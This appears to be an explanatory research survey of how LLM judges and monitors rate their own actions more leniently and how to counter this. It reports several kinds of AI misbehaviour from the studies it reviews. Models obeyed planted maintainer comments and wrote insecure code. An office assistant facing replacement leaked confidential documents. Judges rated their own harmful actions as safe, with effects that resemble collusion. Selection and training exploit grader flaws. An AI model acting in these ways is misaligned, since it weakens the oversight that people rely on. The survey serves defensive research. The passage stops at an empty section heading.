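| Fresh context | In the user's message, as a proposed patch for the issue | Rate the correctness of the patch |
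| Previous turn | In the model's own preceding reply | Now rate the correctness of the patch above |
| Same turn | In the reply that also contains the rating | Write a patch for the issue, then rate the correctness of your patch |

All three prompts ask for a short explanation and use the same scale, from 1 for a patch that is fundamentally wrong to 10 for one that should pass every test. Khullar and colleagues also varied the wording of the fresh-context prompt, for example by asking the model to judge fairly or objectively. This changed the ratings very little, so stricter-sounding wording alone probably doesn't explain why the fresh-context prompt got lower ratings.

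Chat software labels each part of a conversation as the user's turn or the assistant's. Developers can also use it to insert text into the assistant's turn, which they call prefilling, so that turn may contain a code patch the model didn't write. Researchers can therefore vary whether an action is presented as the model's own separately from whether the model produced it.

### Separating origin from presentation

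An evaluation is on-policy when a model judges actions that it produced itself, and off-policy when the actions came from somewhere else. Combining origin with presentation gives four cases:

| | Presented in a fresh context | Presented as the judge's own |
|---|---|---|
| The judge produced it (on-policy) | A new conversation reviews the agent's patch | The agent answers a follow-up question about its patch |
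| Something else produced it (off-policy) | A model reviews a colleague's patch | A tester pastes a stored patch into the assistant's turn |

Simply comparing how models rate their own work and other models' work mixes several causes together, since a strong model's patches may deserve higher ratings. Such comparisons can mislead, as in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), where agents in a chain of simulated companies had to work out where a defect had entered. With six companies, Claude agents were right 18.5% of the time when the defect arose in their own company and 63.8% when it arose in another. The agents' position in the chain caused this gap, not a tendency to excuse their own side. An agent at the point where the defect entered saw it in its incoming material and blamed the previous agent. Accuracy varied just as widely with position when the whole chain belonged to one company.

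Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ratings of the same action in different formats.

### The actions and the models

The main experiments covered four kinds of action:

| Setting | Actions to judge | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for issues in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems | The judge and other models |
| Code risk | Patches with a security flaw that hidden instructions had induced | The judge and other models |
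| Computer use | 200 scenarios with phishing, scams, malware pop-ups and genuine notifications | Written in advance |
| Confidential email | Disclosures by an office assistant that could forward documents to outsiders | The judge |

For code correctness, the researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. The official tests showed which patches worked. Code correctness is the only one of the four settings with an objective answer for each action.

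To test judgments of code risk, the researchers planted comments that appeared to come from the code's maintainers. The comments asked for changes such as unsafe shell commands or database queries that an attacker could hijack. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked the judge to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. Every patch in this set was dangerous, so the test measures how many the judge lets through but not how many good patches it would block.

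The email setting comes from earlier research on misbehaving agents. In it, a company's assistant faces replacement and can leak documents such as a defence contractor's files.

The ten models in the published ranking are Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, two sizes of gpt-oss, and three sizes of GPT-5. The newest came out in August 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. All ten showed the bias in some setting, but not in every setting.

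### Wrong patches gain the most

GPT-5's AUROC on its own patches fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. This means that, when comparing a working patch with a failing one, GPT-5 ranked the failing patch higher in about 1 in 100 pairs in a fresh context and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. If every rating had risen by one point, AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the change by raising the threshold. Suppose three failing patches get 2, 3 and 5 in a fresh context, and three working ones get 7, 8 and 9. Accepting only patches rated 7 or higher separates them perfectly. If the failing patches each gain three points when presented as the model's own work and the working ones gain nothing, the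 failing ones get 5, 6 and 8, and AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.83. To stop all three failing patches, the developer would now have to reject everything rated 8 or below, including two of the three working patches.

The fresh-context figure of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge of difficult code. In an online discussion of the work, one reader noticed that most models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and wondered whether the task was very easy or the judges were poor. The drop between formats is better evidence than the absolute figure, and developers shouldn't expect their own judges to score that high.

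In one code-risk setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch that carried out an injected instruction when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own. How much this matters in practice depends on the starting rate. If the judge approved 2% of such patches in a fresh context, it would approve 10% when they were presented as its own.

The largest changes came in the email setting. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 as its own action, a score that no sensible threshold would catch. Khullar and colleagues write that reversals in the other direction also occurred but were five to ten times less common.

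*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reports average harm ratings for 65 risky computer-use scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average fell from 82 to 61 when the action, such as clicking a phishing link, was in the model's previous turn. It fell by only 15.6 points in the same-turn format. However, the same-turn format damaged GPT-5's code ratings more, so neither format is reliably safer.

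The computer-use averages exclude responses in which a model substituted a safer action or refused to accept that it had taken the harmful one. A model that objects to an action in its own turn has arguably noticed the danger, so excluding these responses may make the bias look somewhat larger than it is.

### More reasoning doesn't reliably help

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated the risk of its code. The bias did not consistently decline as the reasoning grew longer. It sometimes weakened, but they suspect this was a side effect of the software removing a model's reasoning from earlier turns. After a long stretch of reasoning, the remaining conversation looks less like what the model actually produced.

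Reasoning does seem to help with a related problem, which is whether models correct their mistakes without being asked. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The blind spot is

1 − (share of answers corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected when the error came from the user).

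A model that recovered from 60% of the user's errors but 21% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without separate reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. On one set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it came from the user.

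Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary chat models train mostly on example conversations that contain no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", whereas reasoning models learn from long solutions that often use them. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Fine-tuning a small model on 5,306 solutions from a reasoning model reduced it by 76.0%.

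The two experiments' results on reasoning may differ because they measure different things. A reasoning model may have learned to backtrack when its own calculation goes wrong, but not to rate its last action harshly when a user asks how risky it was. Khullar and colleagues also tested reasoning budgets with only one model in one setting.

### Why tests on stored examples can miss the bias

Developers usually test an evaluator on a fixed set of labelled actions, which they can reuse with every new version. But Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges actions it generated itself, and often shrinks or disappears when it judges stored actions from other sources.

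Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, where the patches appeared in its own turns although it hadn't written them. A developer might see that result, set a threshold and let the agent review its own patches with a follow-up question. The developer would expect the agent to rank about 1 in 100 pairs of patches wrongly, but it might rank 8 to 11 wrongly.

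This comparison changes both the judge and the origin of the code, so Sonnet 4 might have been less prone to the bias. Better evidence comes from a grid in which the models rated their own and one another's code. The gap between the fresh-context and previous-turn ratings was largest when the judge and author were the same model. In their online summary, Khullar and colleagues report that models showed almost no leniency toward their own patches in a fresh context. For code, then, the bias mostly requires that the model produced the action and that the conversation presents it as the model's own.

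They take this as evidence that the model in some way recognises its own answer. A reader of the summary suggested another explanation, that the steps leading up to the action may influence the rating. The experiments don't settle how the effect arises.

Stored examples sometimes reveal the bias. The computer-use scenarios were all written in advance, but the risk ratings still fell. The results for essays are harder to interpret. According to the 2026 paper's text, models rate essays as less harmful when the essays are presented as their own, but its ranking lists seven of the ten models as more self-critical on average. A sign error could explain the discrepancy. In any case, a test on stored actions that finds no bias is weak evidence that none will appear in use.

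A better test has the agent produce the actions, then collects the verdict in exactly the format the product will use. This is harder than reusing an existing collection of actions, because agents rarely do anything dangerous and someone has to label the results. Planted comments are one way around the shortage of dangerous actions. In the code-risk experiment, they caused the judge's own model to write vulnerable code. A test like Apollo Research's, which inserted synthetic attacks into recorded sessions, suits a gate that works in a separate conversation, but it could badly overrate an agent that reviews itself.

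### Saying who wrote the action

Telling the judge who wrote an action had little effect. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh context and told the judge that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three conditions. Perceived risk dropped much more when the patch was in the model's own turn.

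This suggests that telling a reviewer it didn't write the code, as is commonly advised, probably adds little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving that instruction to a separate reviewer, which starts from the requirements and the finished code and is also told to test each claim. The separation and the testing may well help.

Telling a model that it wrote an answer may matter more when the answer is already in the model's turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed or hid the model's first answer, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and asked for a final answer. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the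 advice disagreed with the first answer, showing the model that answer cut the rate from 85.0% to 39.2%.

In a further experiment, the prompt included a statement that the visible answer had come from a different model. This statement apparently cancelled the effect of seeing the answer, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The two findings are compatible. Khullar and colleagues tried to create the bias with a statement in a fresh context, while Kumaran and colleagues removed a preference for an earlier answer by denying that the model had given it. Choosing a latitude is also very different from rating the risk of a command. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias judges in either direction, so developers shouldn't assume labels are harmless in every task.

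### The same claim from a different speaker

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests a situation closer to an agent's work. It takes a wrong claim from an agent's reasoning and presents the same text as a user's message, a tool's response or an entry in the agent's memory. The request to check the work is the same in every condition. The agent doesn't challenge the claim when it appears as its own thought, but identifies and rejects it when it appears to come from an outside source. This suggests that presentation alone can change a verdict, though the experiment measures whether agents flag mistaken claims, not how they rate risky actions.

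Tsui looked for a cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Tsui recorded each model's internal activity when an error was in its own reply and when the same error was in the user's message, then averaged the difference over many errors to get a direction in the model's internal representation. Subtracting that direction while the model processed its own error generally led to more corrections, but shifting the activity in a random direction mostly had little effect. A direction computed on one set of mathematics problems also worked on others.

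This suggests that at least some models have a general signal for who is speaking, and that the signal affects whether they correct an error. Nobody has shown that the same signal causes self-attribution bias in ratings of agent actions. Tsui found a large effect with errors the models hadn't made, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest effect with actions the models had taken themselves.

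Tsui's results for natural mistakes are more modest. When errors from the models' own earlier answers were presented as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that a model knows enough to catch. The model may be unable to recognise many of the others no matter who appears to have made them, so presenting errors as a user's won't get all of them caught.

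### Moving the action to a fresh context

The remedy is to copy the action, and any part of the transcript the judge needs, into a new conversation for review. The same model can do the judging. In the code-correctness experiment, GPT-5 reached 0.99 on its own patches in this format. Claude Code's gate and Codex's reviewer were both designed to judge actions in separate conversations, so their users already have this protection in sessions where the tools work that way.

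The main drawback of judging an action in a fresh conversation is the extra computation. While a model reads a conversation, the server can store intermediate results, called a key-value cache, and reuse them for the next turn. A follow-up question after 50,000 tokens of work therefore requires new processing only for the question and the answer. A fresh conversation begins differently, so the server can't reuse the agent's cache and the judge has to read its material from scratch.

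How much compute this takes depends on what the judge needs to see. *Cross-Context Review* puts a review of finished work at about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in the session that produced it. A gate that needs most of the transcript will take more compute, but it can keep its own cache between checks, which brings the total closer to reading the session twice than to rereading it before every action.

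Full verification, where the judge also writes and runs tests, uses more tokens. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), independent checks of agent-written programs used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per unit of work. A verifier in a fresh context did better than the builder's own tests on 11 planted faults and worse on 1, and the two tied on 34. On one of the services in the study, both approaches caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The builder made no faulty programs in the main experiment, so every fault was planted, and the study can't measure how well the verifier would catch the builder's own mistakes.

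*Cross-Context Review* offers limited support for doing a second review in a new session. A second review in the original session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a new session, and this difference held across three runs. However, the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in the new session were in English, which could have affected both the reviews and the scoring.

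### What longer tasks might change

The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how strong the bias is in a session with hundreds of actions. It might grow as the agent puts more work into a plan, or fade as the action moves further back in the conversation, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test either possibility. They also didn't test whether software that condenses a long transcript might weaken the bias by replacing the agent's own words with a summary.

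The researchers also had few cases in which a model had done something seriously harmful without elaborate staging. The vulnerable patches came from planted instructions, and the email leaks came from a scenario that put the assistant under pressure. The bias measured in the same-turn format may be too small because the test was slightly off-policy. It used actions from a model that hadn't also been asked for a rating.

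In practice, the bias can have the same effect as collusion, in which a monitor deliberately covers for an agent because both are copies of one model. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that scheming caused their results. But a lenient rating lets a dangerous action through whatever the cause, so a developer who has ruled out scheming still has to test for leniency. Nor is it good evidence of scheming, by itself, that a monitor rates its own model's actions leniently.

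## A fresh context with the same model: shared errors and self-preference

Moving an action into a new conversation removes most of the self-attribution bias, because the evaluator no longer sees the action as its own. But the evaluator still has the same training as the agent. If the agent is asked to delete "old branches" and takes that to include branches on the server, a copy of the same model may read the request the same way and approve the deletion. The copy may also show self-preference, even when nothing in the conversation identifies the author.

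### Wrong answers with the author hidden

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that can read images. The models answered questions about medical images, such as where a finding was. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation that contained only the image, the question and the answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

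A model that approves almost everything would also get a high figure, whoever wrote the answers. Jin and colleagues therefore had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it who had written them, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that authorship made no difference. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 wrong answers by other models and 80 of 100 of its own. The odds of acceptance are 60/40, or 1.5, for other models' answers and 80/20, or 4, for its own, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. In this example, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of acceptance rates, which is 80/60, or about 1.33.

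All six models had odds ratios well above 1. These ratios account for differences in how lenient each model is in general and how convincing its errors are to all judges. The last two columns come from a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. They show how much more often, in percentage points, each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Model | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
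|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | +18.7 | +4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | +18.1 | +8.1 |

On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. A general tendency to accept their own answers could therefore explain more than half of the gap on wrong answers. The remaining 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors, but without Gemma-4 that average would be about 3.3 points.

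Even the general tendency could come from repeating the same error rather than from a preference for the model's own writing. A model that mistakenly places a shadow on the left will answer "left" and will later agree with anyone who gives that answer. In another test, Jin and colleagues hid 1,503 wrong answers from the models and had them solve the questions again. The fresh conversation gave the model a correct answer to compare with the old one in only 8.3% of cases. The new answer repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 75.7% of cases, and was wrong in some other way or unresolved in 16.0%.

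The task was also hard for these models. In a sample, they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical images than on everyday ones. An agent's evaluator judges commands rather than medical images, and it can often look facts up. The experiment is good evidence that hiding the author doesn't remove shared errors, but its rates shouldn't be applied to coding gates.

### Agents that check their own solutions

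In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line. Each agent attempted each of 89 tasks three times. Three language models read the records of these runs to find the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and applied the task's official test to find out whether the solution was already right before the agent checked it.

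The agents ran some kind of check 99.5% of the time, although their standing instructions didn't tell them to. The checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and nearly all the rest passed. The solution was wrong in 92.7% of the cases where a check exposed a problem, but right in only 51.5% of the cases where the checks found none.

What a pass is worth depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Here are the published rates for two of the agents, applied to 100 first solutions each:

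| | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 49 | 12 |
| Wrong solutions | 51 | 88 |
| Wrong solutions that the checks exposed | 25 | 61 |
| Wrong solutions that passed | 26 | 27 |
| Right solutions that passed | 45 | 11 |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 caught of its own, presumably because many of Qwen3.5-9B's errors were cruder. But about 64% of the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were correct, compared with only about 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because many more of Qwen3.5-9B's solutions were wrong.

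These checks took place in the agent's own conversation, so self-attribution bias may have contributed to the misses. Merely confirming that a file existed also counted as a pass, even if the task required much more. The 51.5% figure covers only the first round of checks, so it doesn't describe the agents' final judgment. The agents often kept working afterwards, and their average success rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% at the end.

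How much a check helps depends on where its standard comes from. In one run, an agent had to complete a mathematical proof and compile it. The compiler rejected the first version and identified the faulty line, and the agent fixed the proof. The compiler's rules don't depend on what the agent believes. But if an agent misreads a requirement and then writes its own test for it, the test can contain the same misreading and pass.

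Luo and colleagues also tried to teach agents to check better. Qwen3.5 agents worked until they had a complete solution, and then GLM-5.2, a stronger model from another developer, took over to check and repair it. Training Qwen3.5-9B on these continuations raised its success rate from 26.6% to 36.3%, compared with only 27.7% after training on GLM-5.2's complete runs. The gain may not all come from better checking, since the trained agents' first solutions improved too.

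### Claude models as code reviewers

A separate reviewer with its own tools still misses many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewer saw the issue, the code and the patch, but none of the author's messages, and it could write and run tests. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. These are the shares of wrong patches that each reviewer accepted:

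| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

The reviewers caught more wrong patches at higher effort, though Opus caught only one more at high than at medium. They rejected between two and seven of the 35 correct patches, depending on the setting.

The acceptance rates may overstate how often the reviewers were wrong, because the stricter tests are based on the official fix and sometimes require behaviour that the issue never mentions. A copy of Opus 5.5 examined the 55 wrong patches and judged that the tests did this for 32 of them. At high effort, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku still accepted 8, 9 and 11 of the other 23. With so few patches, there is no longer clear evidence that more effort helps any of the models.

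Many of the misses were errors of judgment, since 111 of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewer may have decided that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour, which was reasonable for some patches. If a gate returned only "allow", an auditor wouldn't see that the reviewer had noticed the defect.

Memory may be another source of shared errors, since an agent built on the same model as the judge could write its patch from the same memory of the official fix. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the issue. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled, compared with 31% for issues where it recalled only part of the fix. It may have compared the patches with the fix it remembered instead of testing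 them carefully, although the issues it fully recalled could also be harder to review.

Shen and colleagues' study shows that a fresh context, working tools and high effort together don't reliably stop plausible mistakes. It doesn't show whether Claude is easier on Claude's work, because the patches came from public submissions by many agents. The study also didn't include a reviewer from another developer.

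### Recognition, familiarity or better work

Researchers first studied self-preference in models that compare texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own outputs because they recognise them. Three models could pick out their own text more than half the time without special training. Fine-tuning could make recognition nearly perfect, and models that recognised their own text better also tended to prefer it more strongly.

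This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) points out that a preference for a certain style may lead a model both to write that way and to favour its own text. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text gives stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but it may also change other things about the model.

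Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity as the explanation in 2024. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A text's perplexity is lower when the model gives its tokens higher probabilities. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token gets 0.1. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity texts more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity, so this bias can look like self-preference. If judges favor a text because its wording is familiar, removing the author's name won't help, because the wording stays the same.

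A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, and saw each pair in both orders. Strong models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. In mathematics, when only one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

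But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B was rarely the one that was wrong. For example, in 100 hypothetical comparisons, a judge might be right in 95 and choose its own answer in 90 of those, then be wrong in 5 and choose its own answer in 4 of those. Its self-preference would be justified in 90 of 94 cases, or 96%, but it would still choose its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

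### Separating bias from a hard question

Even the 86% may not be self-preference. If a question is too hard for the judge, it may also choose a wrong answer that another model wrote. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added this comparison to four earlier experiments. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. The excess self-preference is

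P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer),

with the question and the reference answer unchanged. Some of the results were:

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
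| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the self-preference in the original measurements exceeded this control. For many smaller models no self-preference remained, but some of the largest still favoured their own errors by about 20 points. On the summary task, taken from Panickssery and colleagues, the judge chose other models' worse summaries more often than its own. That result is based on 59 summaries that GPT-5 had labelled as worse, so it isn't strong evidence against the original finding.

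These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment, in which every model was easier on its own errors, but the two tests used different kinds of questions. Roytburg and colleagues used only questions that the judge had also got wrong. The medical experiment included wrong answers to questions that the judge had answered correctly, so it had a good reason to reject them. The statistical adjustment for each model and question should remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all. A model may therefore be lenient toward its own errors largely because it doesn't know the correct answer, and the larger models may also have some real self-preference.

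Shared errors and self-preference can both let a dangerous action through, but the choice of remedy depends on which is the cause. Rewording an action or hiding its author might reduce a preference for familiar text, but neither would supply a fact that both copies of the model lack.

### Hiding names and adding reasoning

Removing model names from the evaluator's input is easy and can prevent one kind of bias. Lehr and colleagues asked models to pair model names with good and bad words. OpenAI's API didn't tell GPT-4o which model it was, and its choices there favoured GPT over Gemini 52.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. This rose to 94.3% when the prompt said it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini. In further tests, this preference for the assigned identity also affected judgments of job candidates and AI products.

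Preferring a company's name differs from being lenient toward a command, and Khullar and colleagues found that stating who had written a patch hardly changed its risk rating. There is still no reason to tell a gate that it and the agent are both Claude. But in the medical experiment, the models were lenient toward their own errors even though every author was hidden.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and least often when they reasoned at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of this with their control and found that reasoning helped in some cases but tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Reasoning can improve a judge's verdicts on hard questions in general without making it treat its own errors and other models' errors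 more equally.

### Another model, or several

In the medical experiment, the six models on average accepted other models' wrong answers 17.6 points less often than their own, but they also accepted other models' correct answers 10.5 points less often. As a rough guide, this suggests that a gate from another developer might stop more dangerous actions, but also more acceptable ones.

The judge's ability also matters, and Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also better judges of them, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task. A weak outside model could therefore miss more errors than a strong copy of the agent. Developers should compare candidate judges on the errors their own agent makes, because a general ranking won't show which candidates miss the same errors as the agent.

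Adding a second judge helps only as far as the two make different mistakes. The code review study allows a direct check, because Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort reviewed the same 55 wrong patches:

| | Haiku rejected | Haiku accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus rejected | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Opus accepted | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 27 | 28 | 55 |

If a patch had to satisfy both reviewers, 21 wrong patches would still get through, compared with 26 for Opus alone. If the reviewers' errors were independent, about 13 would get through (26 × 28 / 55). Shared training may explain part of the overlap, but some patches are probably hard for any reviewer. Testing a third reviewer from another developer on the same patches would help separate these two explanations.

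Majority votes have the same limitation. If three judges each err in 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, the same as a single judge.

Benchmark designers already use second judges, some more independent than others. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues took the majority verdict of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that weren't under test. The three models that annotated the terminal agents' runs also came from different developers. On 20 runs that people had checked, they were right in 77% to 87% of cases. One of them, GLM-5.2, was also one of the agents under study, but the official test decided whether each solution was correct, so a lenient annotator couldn't cause a failed run to be counted as a success.

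By contrast, Shen and colleagues used two Claude models to classify what the Claude reviewers had written, and a third call to Claude to settle disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between the two models shows consistency, not accuracy. A small human check can be more useful than adding another model. In the medical study, a model labeled answers by comparing them with a reference. An expert reviewed 100 of those labels and agreed with 98.

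### Evidence that can contradict the model

The most promising remedy is to give the evaluator an observation that could prove the action wrong. Jin and colleagues built a procedure for this that uses the same model throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer.
2. From the two answers, and without the image, it writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
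3. In a fresh conversation, it answers that question from the image without seeing either answer.
4. It decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which came first.

The procedure reviews only answers that the model initially accepted. In the main comparison, it cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that it also raised the share of correct answers rejected from about 16% to 38%. A gate with those error rates would still be poor. Solving the question again and comparing the answers was worse than the ordinary check. It accepted at least 83% of wrong answers on every dataset because the model kept repeating its error.

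The observation has to be relevant to the point in dispute. In a further test, models judged whether a marked region was, for example, in the left or right half of a scan. They were correct in 48.3% of attempts without help, 57.3% when told the region's horizontal position, and 44.3% when told its vertical position, which was true but irrelevant. Simply giving an evaluator more context may therefore do little to improve its verdicts.

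An agent's evaluator can often use better evidence than a model's reading of an image. For the branch deletion, software could show who last changed each branch and whether its work exists elsewhere. A copy of the agent might share the agent's assumption that the branches are abandoned, but a record of three colleagues changing them last week would contradict that assumption. Claude Code already provides this kind of evidence when it checks for unsaved work before a reset.

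Running code gives similar evidence, and failures are more informative than passes. In the patch study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included an input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run. An auditor can repeat these demonstrations without trusting the reviewer. The terminal agents' failed checks also usually identified real errors, while their passes often came from checks that were too narrow. Tests that existed before the task, or that someone other than the agent wrote, are less likely to repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

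### The missing comparison between gates

Claude Code's gate and Codex's reviewer each use a model from the same developer as the agent. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a test with another developer's model as the judge. Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against both products, but both the agent and the judge differed between them, so its results can't show whether either judge is too lenient toward models from its own family.

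A direct test would collect dangerous actions from both agents and show all of them to both gates. Suppose Anthropic's gate missed 15% of Claude's dangerous actions and 10% of GPT's, while OpenAI's gate missed 12% of Claude's and 17% of GPT's. Each gate's miss rate would be 5 percentage points higher for its own family's agent. If OpenAI's gate instead missed 20% of Claude's and 15% of GPT's, Claude's actions would be harder for both gates to judge, and swapping the gates would let more of Claude's dangerous actions through. The test would also need acceptable actions from each agent, to check whether a gate blocks more of the other family's actions whether or not they are dangerous.

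## Using a model's own grades and reports to train it

An evaluator that wrongly approves one dangerous action in ten does limited harm as long as the agent isn't looking for the actions that the evaluator overrates. Training the agent on the evaluator's verdicts rewards it for finding them. *Veritas* (2026), a paper about writing evaluators for agent tasks, argues that a self-improvement loop with a flawed evaluator optimises for the flaw rather than the task. If the model in training is also the evaluator, it probably has the same blind spots in both roles, and training can change how it evaluates too.

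### How choosing the best score finds a grader's mistakes

The effect appears even without training, when a developer has a model make several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 70% of attempts are right and score 8 out of 10, 28% are wrong and score 3, and 2% are wrong but score 10 because of a flaw in the grader. As a gate with a threshold of 7, this grader would do well, since it would approve every right attempt and stop 28 of every 30 wrong ones. Here is what happens when it picks the best of several attempts:

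| Attempts per task | Average score of the chosen attempt | Chosen attempt is right | Chosen attempt is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 70% | 2% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 16 | 8.6 | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 9.5 | 27% | 73% |

With n attempts, the chosen one is right only if at least one attempt is right and none is overrated, which has a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ. Choosing among a few attempts helps because it discards the ordinary failures, but as the number of attempts grows, it becomes more likely that one is overrated and gets chosen. A developer who looked only at the score would choose 64 attempts.

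In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share it approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When it picked the one it judged best of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. With a larger judge from the same model family, the gap was still 37.8 points.

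Training repeats this selection, and each round starts with a model that produces more attempts that the grader overrates. If one round raised the share of overrated attempts in the example from 2% to 4%, the highest-graded of 16 attempts would be an overrated one 48% of the time instead of 28%.

### Self-rewarding models

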